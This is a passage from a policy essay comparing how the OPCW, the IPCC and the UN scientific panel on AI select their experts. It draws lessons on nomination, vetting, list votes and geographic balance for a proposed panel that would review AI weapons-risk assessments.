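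The lack of transparency is easier to fix. In 2004 the OPCW reported the number of nominees, the number of states that had nominated them and the names of those the Director-General had appointed. An AI panel could publish the same information for each round, broken down by region and speciality, with a short explanation of the final choice. Outsiders could then see whether an all-Western intake reflected the appointer's preferences or a lack of non-Western nominees. Publishing the names of unsuccessful candidates would reveal more, but it might discourage good people from applying, particularly those who work in secret laboratories.

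The Director-General's powers beyond appointment are a harder problem. The Director-General sets a working group's questions, receives members' conflict-of-interest declarations, decides whether a member should step aside, and can dismiss a Board member for "just cause". Some rules partly offset these powers. Board members elect their own chair every year, and they must attach a working group's report to their annual report without changing it. If Board members cannot agree, their report includes the minority view.

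These safeguards may be enough for an advisory body. But on a panel that reviews weapons-risk assessments, an official under pressure could remove an inconvenient reviewer halfway through a case by finding a conflict of interest. It would be better for one official to appoint the panel and for somebody else, perhaps a small committee of former judges or scientists, to decide on conflicts and dismissals.

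### Complaints about balance at the OPCW

States complain about balance at the OPCW, but mostly about bodies other than the Scientific Advisory Board. In the October 2025 statement, Blaak Sow called for equitable geographic distribution among the secretariat's staff. The ambassador also defended every state's right to nominate experts to the body that advises on administration and finance, and wanted its members to come from a broad range of regions. The ambassador mentioned the Scientific Advisory Board only to suggest that it do more for victims of chemical weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has asked for more equitable representation in the OPCW's policy-making organs, where states vote. The UK government, by contrast, applauded the OPCW's efforts to increase geographical representation in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*.

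The most bitter disputes have been about the choice of investigators. In 2017 Russia wanted a "balanced" team to examine a suspected chemical attack in Syria, according to Interfax's *OPCW mission in Syria shouldn't serve anyone's geopolitical interests* (2017). A Russian diplomat later insisted, according to TASS, that such teams should not come only from countries whose governments were openly hostile to Syria's. As Syria's ally, Russia had an obvious interest in discrediting the investigations, but its demand is hard to dismiss. American officials would surely make a similar one if a team reviewing their assessment came entirely from countries friendly to China.

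The Convention lets states refuse individual inspectors, but changing the investigators would not have satisfied Russia or China on every point, because some of their objections are to the work itself. Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations calls the OPCW team that identifies those responsible for attacks "illegitimate", and Shen argues that the team's work exceeds what the Convention allows.

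The secretariat has responded to geographic imbalance on the Board. The six people appointed after the 2002 call came from Argentina, Germany, Norway, South Korea, Spain and the United States, so four were from the Western group and none were from Africa or Eastern Europe. In the next call, in February 2004, the OPCW announced that the Director-General would favour candidates from underrepresented regions. That December, member states enlarged the Board from 20 seats to 25 through the OPCW's *Addition of Five Seats to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), which made it easier for the Director-General to appoint such candidates. The Board has become more varied since then, but Africa, with more than a quarter of the OPCW's member states, held only three of the 25 seats in January 2025.

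The UN Secretary-General recently received a similar power over a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The General Assembly created the panel in December 2024 and left the Secretary-General to appoint its 21 members, which he did in July 2025. States had no vote on the list, though they did on the list for the UN's AI panel. Filling the panel took about seven months from the resolution, which again suggests that a single appointer is fast. But France, Russia and the United Kingdom, three of the states that know most about nuclear weapons, had voted against creating the panel before any members were chosen.

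## Selection by an elected bureau: the IPCC

The IPCC's member governments elect a Bureau of 34 people, and groups within the Bureau choose the reports' authors.

Scientists cannot apply to the IPCC directly, although people often describe the process as an open call. In March 2025, the IPCC invited nominations for its seventh assessment report in a letter to each country's focal point (IPCC, 2025). Only governments, accredited observer organisations and Bureau members could nominate. The confusion may come from a later stage, when anyone with relevant expertise can register to comment on the drafts.

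Most would-be authors therefore need an official to put them forward. The focal point, often a ministry or a weather service, assesses the applicants and forwards some of them (Tandon 2025, *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*). Some focal points nominate people more readily than others. The UK's will nominate anyone who meets its selection criteria, according to the British guidance, *Contributing to the IPCC*.

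A scientist whose government does not nominate them can seek nomination from an observer organisation, such as a university that the member governments have admitted to IPCC meetings. The procedures in IPCC (2018) also let the Bureau choose "other experts as appropriate" whom it knows through their publications. That clause is worth copying because it lets the selectors fill a gap that every nominator has missed.

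### Who elects the selectors

Only governments can nominate candidates for the Bureau. Under the election rules in IPCC (2023), each member state has one vote, the ballot is normally secret, and a candidate needs a majority. Europe has eight seats, Africa seven, Asia six and the other three regions four each, while the chair represents no region. Once a region has filled its quota, its remaining candidates can no longer be elected. The three working groups write separate volumes, and each has two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developing country.

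Each working group has its own bureau of nine or ten people, who choose the authors for their volume from the nominations without involving the full Bureau. A government that wanted to keep out a particular scientist would have to persuade several people from different regions, which is harder than pressuring one Director-General. The co-chairs also normally serve only one term, so they have less reason to please the governments that elected them.

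The Bureau is still fairly close to governments. Every member needed a government's nomination to stand for election, and IPCC procedures allow a government representative to accompany a member to Bureau meetings. Allowing representatives to attend would be a mistake for an AI review panel, because a state could find out who had argued for appointing its critics.

### How a working group chooses

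Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) gives dates for the group's selection process. Nominations closed on 17 April 2025, and support staff spent the next week sorting them and matching candidates' expertise to keywords that the group's bureau had agreed on. Bureau members then had three weeks to identify 15 candidates for each chapter.

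In a second round, they proposed people for particular roles. Coordinating lead authors run a chapter, lead authors write it, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with reviewers' comments. The co-chairs circulated draft teams on 6 June. After comments and revisions, the bureau settled the list in Geneva on 1 July. Two of the people it chose declined, and it replaced them.

The bureau members of Working Group III, which covers ways of limiting climate change, ranked the nominees independently for almost six weeks before they discussed anyone, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025). This makes it harder for members to defer to a senior colleague or to trade support for each other's favourites. An AI panel could do the same with almost no extra effort or expense.

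Under the procedures, each author team should cover a range of scientific views and expertise, represent different regions, mix newcomers with experienced authors, and balance men and women. The regional aim includes having at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. The procedures do not rank these aims, so the selectors have a lot of discretion, but each working group must report to the member governments on how it selected authors and how far it achieved the aims. Governments can give general guidance, but the procedures do not provide for a vote on individual names.

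In figures from IPCC (2021), the share of nominations that succeeded rose slightly between the fifth and sixth assessments. It then fell to 18% for the seventh.

| Report | Nominations | Selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth assessment | 3,598 | 831 | 23% |
| Sixth assessment | about 2,827 | 743 | 26% |
| Seventh assessment | 3,771 | 664 | 18% |
| Seventh, Working Group I | 1,019 | 193 | 19% |
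| Seventh, Working Group II | 1,541 | 249 | 16% |
| Seventh, Working Group III | 1,211 | 222 | 18% |

The 18% slightly understates a scientist's chances because the total of 3,771 adds together the three groups' nominations, and many people were candidates for more than one group.

The IPCC had more nominees to choose from than the OPCW, with nearly six per seat compared with about four in the OPCW's 2002 round, but its bigger advantage is the number of seats. A bureau filling 200 seats can make up for a gap in one chapter with its choices for another, while an official filling six cannot. A small AI panel would have the same difficulty as the OPCW, even if it copied every IPCC rule.

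Experience with the IPCC seems to improve a nominee's chances considerably. In Working Group I, 43% of nominees who had previously served as authors or review editors were selected, compared with 14% of newcomers. In Working Group II, which covers the impacts of climate change, the figures were 33% and 13%, based on numbers in the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025). Working Group III, which may count newcomers differently, shows no such advantage. Former authors may be better qualified, but selectors may also prefer people they know. On an AI panel, which would have far fewer candidates, the same preference could soon shut out newcomers, so the panel should limit how long members can serve.

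### When the United States stopped nominating

In 2025 the IPCC had to choose its authors without nominations from the American government. In February the United States sent no delegation to a meeting in Hangzhou, China, where governments agreed the outlines of the new reports. Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* reports that NASA also stopped one of its IPCC participants from attending and cut the funding for a unit that supported the authors. The State Department, which had nominated American experts under every previous administration, then cancelled the federal nomination process.

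Ten American universities and research institutions had observer status at the IPCC, so each could nominate people in its own right. They formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU), an association of Earth and space scientists. On 20 March the alliance opened a website where researchers could apply. AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025) encouraged them to apply through the government as well, since it was unclear whether the federal process would go ahead. The alliance's deadline was 4 April, less than two weeks before the IPCC's. According to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*, the alliance's members submitted 284 nominations.

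When the IPCC published its list in August, 55 of the authors worked in the United States, by Tandon's count. Only the United Kingdom had more, with 59. The United States had 74 of 721 authors in the previous cycle. Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* gives a figure of 46 American researchers for the new cycle, but also reports a decline, from 210 in the fifth cycle.

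The government's withdrawal probably explains only part of the latest drop. The whole author list was shorter this time, and the United States would have had about 68 authors if it had kept its share, so the shortfall is nearer 13 than 19. Pamela McElwee, the Rutgers University professor who chairs the alliance, told Inside Climate News that the loss of federal support was not the only cause, and that having fewer Americans had made room for others. McElwee has an interest in the alliance looking successful, but the longer decline supports her view.

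Universities also seem to have worked well as nominators. If all 55 authors came from the alliance's 284 nominations, 19% of its nominees were selected, about the same as for nominees in general. Some of the 55 probably had other nominators, which would make the true rate lower. Future Earth, an international research network, had five of its 27 nominees selected, also 19%. The numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that the Bureau treated observers' candidates less favourably.

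The alliance had less success in replacing government scientists. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the main federal agency for weather and ocean research, had eight authors in the previous cycle but only one this time, whom the IPCC listed as retiring in April 2025. That drop accounts for seven of the 19 lost authors. President Trump had reportedly ordered the agency's scientists to stop their work on the assessment, and a university could not overrule that order by nominating them. Such a loss would do more harm to an AI panel, because so many weapons specialists work for governments.

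The IPCC also expects whoever nominates an author to cover the travel costs, with some help for authors from poorer countries. The State Department had stopped paying for Americans, so AGU and the alliance raised money to send them. An observer with no travel budget might be able to nominate only people whose employers will pay, which for an AI panel could mean people from AI companies.

Electing people as individuals also makes it harder for their governments to remove them, as Katherine Calvin's case shows. Calvin was NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of Working Group III when the Trump administration fired her from the agency. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said in 2025 that she would stay on as co-chair and that "we see no route to her leaving that role in the future". The election rules provide for replacing a Bureau member who resigns or cannot serve, but they have no procedure for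 a government to recall one. An AI panel should have the same protection, so that a state cannot remove a member by withdrawing its support.

On 7 January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, according to Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* (2026) explains that for UN bodies this meant ending participation or funding. The withdrawal did not remove the authors, and the next day the alliance announced that more than 70 American citizens and US-based experts, including committee members as well as authors, would continue in their IPCC roles. In December 2025 the alliance had also put forward 33 people for a separate report on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

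### What a second nomination route can and cannot do

The American episode is a good reason to give an AI panel at least two sets of nominators. If only governments could nominate, a boycott by one government would rule out most of that country's experts. With a second set of nominators, the panel could still recruit them.

However, nearly all the climate authors' evidence is public, so a professor at Rutgers can read it without Washington's permission. AI reviewers would lack this advantage. If the United States boycotted an AI review panel and Princeton nominated one of its own biosecurity experts, that person could help review a South Korean assessment, provided South Korea agreed to open its files to an American. But no one could review the secret parts of the American assessment without the American government's consent.

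Universities, like the scientific academies, cannot grant security clearances. A professor who holds a clearance from earlier government work might still be unable to share secrets with foreign colleagues. So a second route protects the supply of reviewers but not the panel's access to files. Access is the bigger problem if the boycotting state is home to the leading AI companies.

The second route also depends on governments, because IPCC member governments decide which organisations become observers. The American universities could act within weeks because they were already observers. The founders of an AI panel should therefore admit a broad set of universities and scientific academies as observers at the start, before any state has a nominee it wants to block.

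### What hundreds of volunteers make possible

IPCC authors are volunteers, although many still draw salaries from their employers. In its letter announcing the results, IPCC (2025) estimated the workload for lead authors at several months, on top of meetings. If "several" means three, 664 people would contribute about 166 years of work, while a panel of 20 reviewers of AI assessments giving the same time would contribute five years.

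This labour lets the IPCC cover a huge literature and check the result thoroughly. Working Group III's chapters typically have 10 to 21 authors besides coordinators and review editors, so a chapter can include several specialities and more than one school of thought. Authors can also bring in outside experts to help with particular passages, and many hundreds of people contribute in this way (IPCC, 2024). The IPCC invites nominees who are not selected to review the drafts, so it still gets useful criticism from them.

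Experts comment on the drafts in a first round, and experts and governments comment in a second. With this many people involved, one biased or careless author is unlikely to do much damage. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so readers can check how the authors handled a particular objection.

A panel that handles secret files could not let every interested expert register as a reviewer, as the IPCC does, and its authors could not simply ask a colleague for help with a difficult paragraph. At most, it could publish an edited version of the review comments, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the authors had ignored a good objection.

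Short deadlines would also cause problems for an AI panel. The IPCC normally allows at least six weeks for the first round of comments and eight for the second, or at least 14 weeks in total, not including writing time. A company could release a new model in that time. Volunteers can spread several months of work over three years, but few people with another job can set aside a month at short notice when a state submits its assessment. The panel would probably have to pay its reviewers or their employers for the time.

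Slow selection matters less. The IPCC took about four months from its call for nominations to the Bureau's final lists, which would be acceptable for a standing panel or a roster that changes every few years. But an elected bureau should not also choose the team for each case, because negotiating over five names could take longer than the review. The bureau could approve the roster and let a small secretariat assign members to cases under fixed rules.

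Some of the IPCC's checks would also work on a small scale. A review editor with access to the files, but no say in the team's conclusion, could confirm that the team had answered the state's objections. The panel could publish statistics on its nominees and members, as the working groups do. The team could set out any serious disagreement among its members, much as IPCC authors must identify competing views that have significant scientific support.

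Electing the bureau has not stopped governments from fighting over the IPCC's timetable. The panel suspended its October 2026 session in Addis Ababa after an impasse of nearly three years over when to publish the seventh assessment (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*). Some governments want all three volumes in 2028, to inform a UN review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while others want to spread them over 2028 and 2029 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). At a resumed session in early December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again (Carbon Brief, 2026, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*). Meanwhile, the assessment's authors have to write without knowing when their reports are due. On an AI panel, a state that expected a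 bad finding would have a strong reason to start a similar dispute, so the founding text should fix the deadline for each review.

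## An open call followed by a vote of states: the UN scientific panel on AI

Anyone with the right expertise could apply for the UN's scientific panel on AI without asking a government. Governments could also nominate people and had the final vote, but they voted on a finished list of 40 names.

### How the UN filled 40 seats

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's founding resolution, sets out the selection rules in one paragraph. The Secretary-General had to publish a call with criteria and then recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The criteria were expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. The Secretary-General also had to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration to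 nominations from Member States". No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants for the unpaid position filled in a form and emailed a CV of up to three pages, both in English. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* listed fields from computer vision to international law but set no minimum qualification. By contrast, applicants for the UN's panel on nuclear war needed a doctorate, ten years' experience and articles in peer-reviewed journals, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

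More than 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied for the AI panel, and the UN chose about 1.5% of them. The IPCC's 18% selection rate is not directly comparable, because its nominators had already filtered the candidates. Applying to the UN took only a form and a CV, and many applicants may have had no serious chance.

An open call also creates a lot of reading. At 15 minutes each, 2,600 applications take 650 hours, or about 16 weeks for one person working full time. The UN announced its list on 4 February 2026, 14 weeks after the deadline. Three organisations shared the work, so they could easily have read every application once, but they could not have checked the claims in every CV.

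Guterres called the review by these three bodies (the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technologies office) "independent", but the digital technologies office answers to him as Secretary-General. The same three bodies now help to staff the panel's secretariat. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments wanted to limit the UN to administrative support, partly because its agencies compete with one another for work on AI. Yet the resolution left the screening to the Secretary-General.

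The United Nations' FAQ page gives the total number of applicants and countries, but not the number of applicants from each region, how many applicants governments nominated, or how many of those nominees got seats. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much "due consideration" affected the chances of government nominees. Russia's nominee got a seat, but one case does not show whether a government's support helped.

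Some applicants may also have faced screening in their own countries. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* told researchers at the Algerian university to submit their files to their home institution by 20 October for a "national validation step" before applying to the UN. The UN did not require this step, and researchers could have applied directly, but someone who works for a state university might hesitate to skip it. A future call could state prominently that applicants do not need anyone's approval, though this would not protect them if their employer objected.

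### The bargaining over who would choose

Negotiators considered other designs in 2025 before settling on this one. In February the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities*, which gathered ideas from early consultations, suggested an open nomination process under a selection committee. In March Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, proposed a panel in two parts. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to it, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil society project that followed the negotiations.

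Under the May draft, a 20-person appointment committee would have chosen the panel's members. States would have nominated and elected half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half (CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*). This was the closest the talks came to the IPCC's elected bureau. Governments would not have chosen the scientists directly, but they would have had some control over who did.

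The second revised draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated 4 June, replaced the committee with the open call and the list of 40. After that, negotiators mostly argued about how much weight to give governments' nominees and how many members could come from one place.

| Text (2025) | Weight for nominations | Limit on members from one place |
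|---|---|---|
| Second revised draft, 4 June (United Nations) | "Due consideration" for nominations from states and others | None |
| Third revised draft, later in June (United Nations) | The same | Two per nationality |
| Fourth revised draft, 17 July (United Nations) | None mentioned | Two per affiliation |
| Adopted resolution, 26 August (UN General Assembly) | "Due consideration" for nominations from states only | Two per nationality or affiliation |

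In a covering letter, Chan Valverde (2025), one of the two diplomats leading the talks, put the July draft under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a state objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Presumably at least one state did, because the adopted text restored both the preference for governments' nominees and the nationality cap. It did not restore the words "other nominations" from the June drafts, so a university's nominee had no claim to the special consideration that a government's nominee received.

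According to Oweke, the bloc of 134 developing countries wanted governments to have more involvement in nominating experts and a link through which they could guide the panel's administration, while the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke negotiated for one of the two sides, but both sides' public statements fit this account. On the day of adoption, the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) said the bloc had stressed "meaningful participation in nomination processes". The European Union said it had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

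The two sides did not give their reasons in these statements, so their motives have to be inferred. A developing country's government might see nomination as the surest way to get its scientists noticed. Officials with thousands of short CVs to read will recognise a famous American university more readily than a good one in Algeria or Bolivia. Some governments probably also wanted members who would listen to them.

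Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, gives another explanation in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She says independence was contentious because the Global South knows what it is like to depend on systems it did not build and cannot inspect. That is a good reason for developing countries to want their scientists on the panel, but a weaker one for wanting their governments to pick them.

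Rich countries had little to lose by opposing government involvement. Their scientists would probably get seats anyway, because they tend to have the publications, fluent English and well-known employers that help in an open competition. Western governments may also have worried about whom China and Russia would nominate. They had also seen the example of the IPCC, where Oweke notes that government approval of reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Their concern for independence may still have been sincere.

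The two sides might well swap positions over a panel that reviewed weapons-risk assessments. The states with the most to lose would be those with leading AI companies, chiefly the United States and China, and some of the governments that wanted no channel of influence in 2025 would strongly want one. A developing country with no AI industry would have no assessment of its own to protect, so it might prefer reviewers who were independent of all governments.

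### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 member states did not vote, so 61% of the membership voted for the list.

The vote took place only because the United States asked for one. Its delegate, Lauren Lovelace, registered a "strong objection to the establishment of the [Panel] as currently constituted" and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She also complained about how the UN had chosen the members, but neither the UN's account nor the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions her criticising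 any of them by name. Two of the members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, were American professors. The United States would hardly have accepted a panel of 40 other people, since it thinks "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

Yet six months earlier, the United States had allowed the founding resolution to pass without a vote. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against. American officials may have later changed their minds about the AI panel, or they may have cared less about it while it was only a plan. Either way, a state that accepts the rules for choosing a panel may still reject the panel that results.

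Ukraine supported the panel and had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it, but it had "serious reservations" about one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. The Associated Press describes Neznamov as an expert in AI regulation, ethics and governance. Ukraine's delegate said that he had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that these raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

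Ukraine is at war with Russia and might have opposed any Russian with ties to the state. Still, outsiders can check a claim about a person's job, which makes it more useful to a selection body than a general complaint about Russian influence. States had little time for such checks. IISD, which reports on UN negotiations, says the list was announced on 4 February, eight days before the vote, so a delegation would have had to check five people a day to cover everyone.

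A better selection process could have addressed Ukraine's objection, either by choosing another Russian or by publishing enough about Neznamov's work for states to judge the conflict of interest. The vote tally includes both an abstention over one name and a vote against having the panel at all, and neither is evidence about the competence of the other 39 members. The two accounts of the meeting give no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's.

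### One list or 40 names

The draft of 4 June called for a "closed list", which suggests that states were to accept or reject the list without changing it. Later drafts dropped the word "closed", but the Assembly still took a single decision on all 40 candidates. Ukraine therefore could not vote against Neznamov without also voting against everyone else. Mexico's delegate praised the balance of the membership but regretted "that a vote was requested on the list as a whole".

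If states had voted name by name, Ukraine could have supported 39 members and opposed only Neznamov, but he would probably have kept his seat. The 27 members of the European Union and 15 other states, including Ukraine, supported the statement welcoming the panel. If all 42 had taken part in the vote and opposed him, along with the United States and the United Kingdom, and the other 77 voting states had supported him, he would have won by 77 votes to 44. Ukraine would have needed 17 of his supporters to switch sides, and some of the 42 would surely have been reluctant to reject individual members.

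In a name-by-name vote, experts from countries with more enemies or fewer friends than Russia would have been at greater risk of removal. The list included experts from Iran and Israel. The bloc of developing countries has well over half the Assembly's members and could remove anyone if it voted together. It has shown no sign of wanting to. G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) supported the whole list and regretted the vote. But if one group of states had removed a Russian, Russia's friends would have had a reason to remove someone else.

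If each of 40 people independently had a 2% chance of rejection, the chance that all of them were approved would be 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. With a 5% chance of rejection, it would fall to 13%. Each rejection would also upset the balance of regions, disciplines, and men and women that officials had built into the list. They would need to find a replacement who restored that balance, and the Assembly would need to vote again.

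Voting on individual names would also affect who applied. A scientist who had publicly criticised several governments would know that delegates might debate that record in New York. Candidates might start to seek support from embassies, and the secretariat might leave out anyone controversial to avoid a dispute. Voting on a whole list protects controversial candidates, but it also protects a badly chosen member, because few states will reject a panel over one name.

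For an AI review panel, the best arrangement is probably a vote on the whole list with a narrow exception. A state could ask for a separate decision on one person, but only on stated grounds that others could check, such as an undeclared job or a false qualification, and not on nationality. States would need more than eight days to review the list, perhaps a month, and the secretariat would keep a few approved reserves so that removing one person did not reopen the whole list. It is unclear whether Neznamov's links to a state-owned bank would have been sufficient grounds for removal, but states would at least have had to discuss them.

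### Outside the military domain

The UN panel on AI could not simply take on weapons-risk assessments, because the preamble of its founding resolution limits "the activities of the Panel" to the non-military domain. Negotiators tightened this wording between drafts. The second revised draft described only an earlier agreement as non-military, and the third said that the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. From the fourth draft onwards, the limit applied to the panel's own activities. No public statement gives the reason, but the change looks deliberate and probably made it easier for military powers to let the resolution pass.

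The exclusion covers only part of a weapons-risk assessment. A terrorist who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using AI for a military purpose. At the June 2026 briefing the European Union suggested that the panel write about cybersecurity and malicious use of AI by non-state actors, so it evidently thinks the mandate allows this. But an assessment also has to consider hostile armies and intelligence services, and it may rest on work by military laboratories. At the same briefing India asked the panel for "strict adherence to the agreed mandate". A panel that examined what a foreign army could do with a stolen model would soon face the same demand.

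The panel's role is to synthesise existing research, so it has no right to ask a government for its test results. In theory, the Assembly could widen the panel's terms of reference at a review in 2027, but that would mean reopening a text that passed by consensus, at a time when the United States rejects the panel altogether. States that want weapons-risk assessments reviewed would do better to set up a separate body and borrow what they can from this one.

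### What a weapons panel could keep

An open call would still be a good way to collect names. It could reach critics whom no ministry would nominate, and scientists in countries whose governments do not answer letters from the UN. The next step would change, because people who may see secrets need vetting, a check on whether they are likely to leak them, sell them or give in to pressure.

No secretariat could properly vet as many people as the 2,600 who applied to the UN, but it could shortlist candidates on expertise and vet only those. A shortlist of three candidates for each of 40 seats would have 120 people. Finding someone to vet them is harder. The UN has no security service that can investigate a biologist's finances and contacts in any of 140 countries, so it would have to ask the biologist's own government. That government could fail the candidate without giving a reason, and so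 regain the veto that the open call had taken away.

A partial solution is to split the check in two. The secretariat would confirm identity, employment, qualifications and declared interests, and anyone who passed could take a seat. The state under review would then decide which secret files each reviewer could see. Someone whose own government disliked them could still join the panel and judge the threat model and the unclassified tests. Some reviewers would see only part of the evidence, but a ministry could not quietly remove its critics at the vetting stage.

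The screening bodies would have to change too. Staff at the ITU or UNESCO can recognise a good machine-learning researcher, but they are poorly placed to judge whether someone knows at which step in making a nerve agent most amateurs fail. Specialists from the OPCW and UNODA could help with that. The strict entry rules of the nuclear war panel would not fit well, since weapons scientists may have published little of their best work and many capable engineers at AI companies have no doctorate. It would be better to test candidates on the work itself. The secretariat could give everyone on the shortlist a fictional assessment with planted mistakes, such as a tiny trial presented as proof of safety, and see who finds them.

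A public vote would reveal the candidates' names, giving every intelligence service a list of people who might read other countries' test results. Some experts' employers would not let them stand for election on those terms. The panel could reduce the danger by publishing its full membership but disclosing the names on each review team only to the state under review until the team had finished.

The UN panel's way of working would need the biggest change. Its 40 members agreed to give one another full access to the drafts and meetings of all seven working groups, Bengio told the Assembly in June. That makes sense for a survey, where a philosopher may spot something the economists missed, but a government would not hand over its assessment on those terms. Reviewers would have to be limited to the files for their own case, so most of the panel could not check a team's work. The panel's existing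 confidentiality rules would not provide this limit, because they only keep outsiders from seeing members' deliberations.

Before the panel released its preliminary report, each member could read the whole text and either sign off or have a disagreement stated at the end, but no one could block the report. According to Bengio, nobody chose to state a disagreement. A team reviewing a government's assessment should have almost the same rule, because otherwise the reviewer closest to that government could hold up the finding. The team might have to remove secrets from a dissent before publishing it, but it should not let the reviewed state do the editing.

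A weapons-risk panel could also use the caps on nationality and affiliation. An article in Tech Policy Press warned that allowing only two members per nationality or affiliation could exclude world-class experts, especially those with two nationalities or several institutional ties. That danger is greater where experts are scarce. But the affiliation cap would stop a single national AI institute or company that hires internationally from filling the panel, which a nationality cap alone would not do.

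It is less clear whether the General Assembly should vote at all. Its approval makes a panel look global, but 117 votes cannot give reviewers access to any American files. Founders could instead limit the vote to states that submit their own assessments for review. This would reward states for taking part and let the governments under review choose their reviewers. It would also exclude most developing countries, whose people are just as vulnerable to an attack. A double majority might be fairer, with the list needing the support of more than half of all member states and more than half of those submitting assessments. If five states submitted assessments, it would take three of them to block the list.

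The UN resolution does not say how to remove a member for misconduct or how to fill a seat that falls vacant during the three-year term, so the founders of a weapons panel would have to add those rules, whoever votes. The UN panel can still produce its survey with 39 authors, but a review team that loses its only specialist in nerve agents cannot wait the 20 weeks that the UN took from opening its call to appointing the panel. A weapons panel should therefore vet some of its runners-up in advance.

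## What geographic balance measures, and why it is wanted

The OPCW, the IPCC and the UN all promise some form of geographic balance, but they measure it differently. Any measure requires deciding which country each person belongs to and which group each country belongs to. Different sensible choices can give the UN's AI panel either a Southern or a Northern majority.

### Sorting people and countries

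A person's country can be the one that issued their passport or the one where they work. Countries can then be grouped by region or level of development.

UN member states formed five regional groups to share out seats fairly, according to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*. The groups reflect diplomatic history as much as geography. The United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* lists Australia and Canada in the Western group, and Japan in the Asia-Pacific group with Bangladesh and Cyprus. Türkiye takes part in both groups but counts as Western in elections. The United States formally belongs to no group but is also counted as Western in elections.

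No agreed line separates developed from developing countries. Tandon, who counted the IPCC's authors, defines the Global South as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Japan, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. This definition puts Singapore in the same group as Malawi, a much poorer country.

The IPCC's seventh assessment shows how much these choices matter. According to the IPCC, 51% of the 664 people it appointed come from developing countries or "economies in transition", a term that mostly means formerly communist countries. Tandon found that half were citizens of Global South countries, but only 42%, or 280 people, worked in one. The 51% and the half are close, but they count different groups of people. A Ukrainian author could count towards the IPCC's figure but not Tandon's, because Tandon places all of Europe in the North.

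The share of authors from developing countries is much lower under a stricter definition of development. For the sixth assessment, the IPCC reported that 44% of authors came from developing countries and economies in transition. Standring's *Participant Diversity* found that only 14% came from countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income, a category that includes India. Most of the authors in the IPCC's 44% therefore came from better-off countries.

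Regional totals can also hide concentration in a few places. About 70 of the IPCC's seventh-assessment authors work in Africa, ten of them at the University of Cape Town. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, named diversity within regions as a priority in African Arguments' *We’re not quite there yet* (2024).

### A Kenyan in London

Of the 59 authors who work in the United Kingdom, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. A Kenyan employed in London would count as African by citizenship but British by workplace.

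Whether to count a Kenyan with a British employer as Kenyan or British depends on the purpose of the count. If the panel wants someone who knows how Kenyan hospitals or power companies work, it should ask when the person last worked in Kenya, which neither nationality nor current employer shows. If it wants Kenyans to feel represented, nationality matters more. Both countries matter for conflicts of interest, since the British employer pays the person's salary and the Kenyan government may be able to put pressure on family at home. The person should probably stay off teams that review either country.

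An AI panel could count the Kenyan under both countries when it applies a limit on members from one place. It could be stricter about seats set aside for Africa, letting someone based in London take the last one only if no qualified person working in Africa had applied. That would be hard on scientists who left home because their country had no suitable laboratory. Scientists have told Carbon Brief that experts from the Global South often find it easier to join the IPCC through a Northern institution. The panel should therefore publish both counts so outsiders can see how much of its balance depends on people who have moved.

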